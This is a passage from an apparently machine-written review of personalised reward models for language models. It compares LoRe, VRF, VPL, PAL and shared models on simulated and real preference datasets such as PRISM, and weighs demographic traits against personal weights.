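| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest when the developer collects one label from each of as many people as possible. This is compatible with the case for repeated answers, because the bound applies to a model that is already fixed and limits how misleading its training loss can be. The developer still needs several choices each from Ruth and Owen to learn that their weights differ. A sensible plan is therefore to collect enough choices per person to estimate their weights, and spend the rest of the budget on more people.

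Ranking options by average utility, the task that Aiyer and Shao study, is easier than predicting any one person. Estimates for individuals can be very rough as long as their errors cancel out when averaged. One of their methods replaces the usual estimate, the logarithm of a person's wins divided by losses, with

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/wins) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/losses).

Someone who chooses a in all four comparisons then gets an estimate of 2.08, whereas the logarithm would be infinite. If everyone's true gap is 1 and β is 1, the average estimate is 0.46 with one comparison per person, 0.69 with two, 0.89 with four and 0.98 with eight. The bias is small after a few comparisons per person, so most of the effort goes into finding people. To detect a difference half as large, the developer needs about four times as many combinations of person and task.

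### Results for simulated people

Personalised models do well on simulated people. Barreto and colleagues defined 13 features of a text, such as its length and number of adverbs, and simulated people who liked or disliked each one. Their model had to learn the features from these people's choices. Given ten choices from each of 500 simulated people it was not trained on, the model correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. Two older language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same ten choices in their prompts.

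PersonalLLM is another test with simulated people, each made by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models in different proportions. In the setting where people differed most, Bose and colleagues reported 93.3% accuracy on newcomers for LoRe and 86.4% for one shared model. Lee and colleagues reran the comparison and got 88.6% for LoRe, 90.5% for the shared model and 95.1% for VRF. When the people were more alike, VRF's lead over the shared model fell from 4.6 points to 1.8.

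These simulated people suit the models unusually well. Each is a mixture of the same ten scorers, as a low-rank model assumes. Each also applies the same weights to every question and always chooses the answer with the higher score, whereas a real person may want brevity one day and detail the next.

### Results for real people

The main test on real people uses PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. Two teams each split the participants at random into two halves and trained a model on one half. For each newcomer from the other half, they used some of the person's choices to fit that person's weights and tested the model on the others. Bose and colleagues had 643 newcomers with about four choices each for fitting, while Lee and colleagues had 623 with almost ten each.

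Both teams also tested two earlier personalised methods, VPL and PAL. VPL compresses a person's choices into a code that the reward model takes as input. PAL represents each person as a point and scores answers by their distance from that point.

| Model | Accuracy on newcomers, Bose and colleagues | Accuracy on newcomers, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No training on PRISM | 57.3% | 54.9% |
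| One shared model | 61.0% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | Not tested | 61.6% |

LoRe beat the shared model by 10 points in Bose and colleagues' original study, but trailed it by half a point when Lee and colleagues reran it. The rerun gave LoRe more choices from each newcomer, which should have helped. It also started from a general language model with 0.6 billion parameters, while the original used features from a reward model that had already learned from many people's preferences. Those features may describe differences between people better. But the shared models scored about the same in both studies, so the richer features would have to help LoRe a great deal and the shared model hardly at all. Model size alone probably isn't the reason, since VRF improved by less than a point when Lee and colleagues used a model with 8 billion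 parameters. Each team was also promoting its own method. Until someone explains the conflict, the 10-point gain isn't a safe basis for planning.

The more cautious estimate is VRF's lead of 1.4 points, or 14 more correct predictions in every 1,000. Even that lead depends on the method's special loss, which discounts uncertain scores. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with the usual loss, accuracy on newcomers fell to 58.1%, about two points below the shared model. With so few choices per person, personal weights can make predictions worse.

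VRF's advantage was clearer in its predicted probabilities. Across old and new participants together, these were off by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 8.4 for the shared model. The shared model's average loss was 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 from predicting 50% every time. But Lee and colleagues didn't test a shared model with a similar correction for overconfidence, so the personal weights may explain only part of the improvement.

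The other dataset of real choices consists of choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Twenty annotators supplied the training data, and another 20 served as newcomers, each supplying 50 choices for fitting. Bose and colleagues report that LoRe beat the shared model by 6.2 points with 100 training choices per annotator, but by only 2.4 with 150, mostly because the shared model improved. In the rerun, LoRe's lead was 2.0 points with 100 choices and 0.6 with 150, and VRF's lead with 150 was 2.0.

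It is unclear how high any of these scores could go. Some people in PRISM gave very different scores to nearly identical answers, so even a perfect model of each person would make many errors. The tests measure only whether a model predicts choices between existing answers. When Lee and colleagues used VRF to select new answers, GPT-5.1 judged the results using a profile of each user, because the users were no longer available. Such judges are unreliable. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that both trained reward models and strong language models reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised answers, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Trained human annotators agreed only moderately with one another.

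### Newcomers from a different group

A random half of PRISM's participants resembles the other half. Both halves signed up for the same study, used the same interface and saw answers from the same language models. The results above therefore measure how well models predict new people from the same population, which is easier than predicting users who differ from the annotators.

Sun and colleagues ran a harder test with 42 people who had chosen between pairs of food lotteries. They set aside a small group of participants as a new type and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the others. Given 16 earlier choices, the model correctly predicted 67.5% of choices for familiar types and 63.1% for the new one. When the model also received the time each choice took, these figures rose to 71.0% and 70.5%.

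Response times help because people tend to decide faster when they care more, as Halpern and colleagues also suggested. In the standard model of quick decisions, the average choice divided by the average time is exactly proportional to the gap in scores. It is less clear that this would work for chatbot answers, because a long answer takes longer to read whatever the person thinks of it. The experiment was also easier in one respect, because the model's inputs included each participant's own ratings of the foods, so it mainly had to learn how the person weighed a good item against a bad one.

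Community Alignment would allow a much larger test. It contains 233,319 comparisons to PRISM's 27,172, and the typical annotator made 67 instead of 19. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Each prompt in PRISM has only one judge, but at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers can separate differences between people from differences between prompts. They could train a model on four of the five countries and test it on the fifth, first with no choices from the new people and then with five or ten. The main experiments in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* don't include this test, and even a good result would apply only to paid annotators.

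### Do demographic traits help?

The evidence so far suggests that a developer would gain little by starting a newcomer with the average weights of people of a similar age or from the same country. In Raj's analysis of PRISM, recorded traits explained almost none of the differences between people's ratings.

A person's country doesn't seem to predict their preferences well either. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* includes a separate survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the five countries. They chose between answers that reflected secular or traditional values, or that emphasised self-expression or security. In every country most people were near the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly towards each combination of values. Some of this spread is due to chance, because each person's position on a scale from 0 to 1 is based on about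 seven choices. Someone who picked at random would typically land about 0.15 from the middle. Still, a developer who gave everyone in a country the same kind of answer would disappoint many of them.

Traits can matter more on some subjects. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses an American survey question about how likely people were to buy an electric car. The answer "not at all likely" ranked first among Republicans but second among people who leaned towards neither party. The researchers picked this question as an illustration, and few requests to a chatbot divide people along party lines.

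A person's own earlier choices usually predict their next choice better than their group does. Suppose half of people choose religious answers 80% of the time and the other half choose them 20% of the time. If a developer has seen one choice from a newcomer and predicts the same again, the prediction will be right 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If the developer knows only that the newcomer belongs to a group in which 60% prefer religious answers, predicting a religious choice will be right 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). The group is the better guide only if more than 80% of its members share the same preference.

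Demographic data still help a developer recruit people whose preferences might otherwise be missing from φ, and check whether the model makes more errors for some groups than for others.

### Is one shared model good enough?

The results on PRISM support using a shared model. The shared model gained about four or five points over a model with no training on the dataset, and personal weights added 0 to 1.4 points in the rerun. Barreto and colleagues show that when everyone has the same preferences, personal weights can't improve the best possible result and generally increase the data needed. A shared model also doesn't need to store anything about its users. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* adds that a single standard may be better where truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

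Average accuracy can hide large errors for a few people. Suppose 10% of users want the opposite answer from everyone else on one question in five, and the same answer on the rest. A shared model that always predicts the majority's answer is right 98% of the time overall. For the minority it is right 80% of the time, and always wrong on the questions where they differ. Perfect personalisation would raise overall accuracy by only 2 percentage points, but would raise accuracy for the minority by 20.

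An average gain of 1.4 points could therefore mean a slight improvement for everyone, or a gain of 14 points for a tenth of users and none for the rest. The averages above can't show which, and neither can individual scores. With nine test choices per person, chance alone could easily shift a typical person's accuracy by 16 points. To find out, researchers would have to combine the results of people with similar preferences. The poor results for Community Alignment's less educated annotators are some evidence that errors are uneven, though the way those annotators were recruited may explain the results.

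Personal weights may not help the people whom a shared model serves worst. Someone with rare preferences is the least likely to resemble the annotators, so φ may lack the feature that matters to them. The chatbot may also never write the answer they want. If every answer is secular, even a reward model that perfectly predicts a religious user's choices can't select a suitable one. In the five-country study, the values in the 21 language models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.
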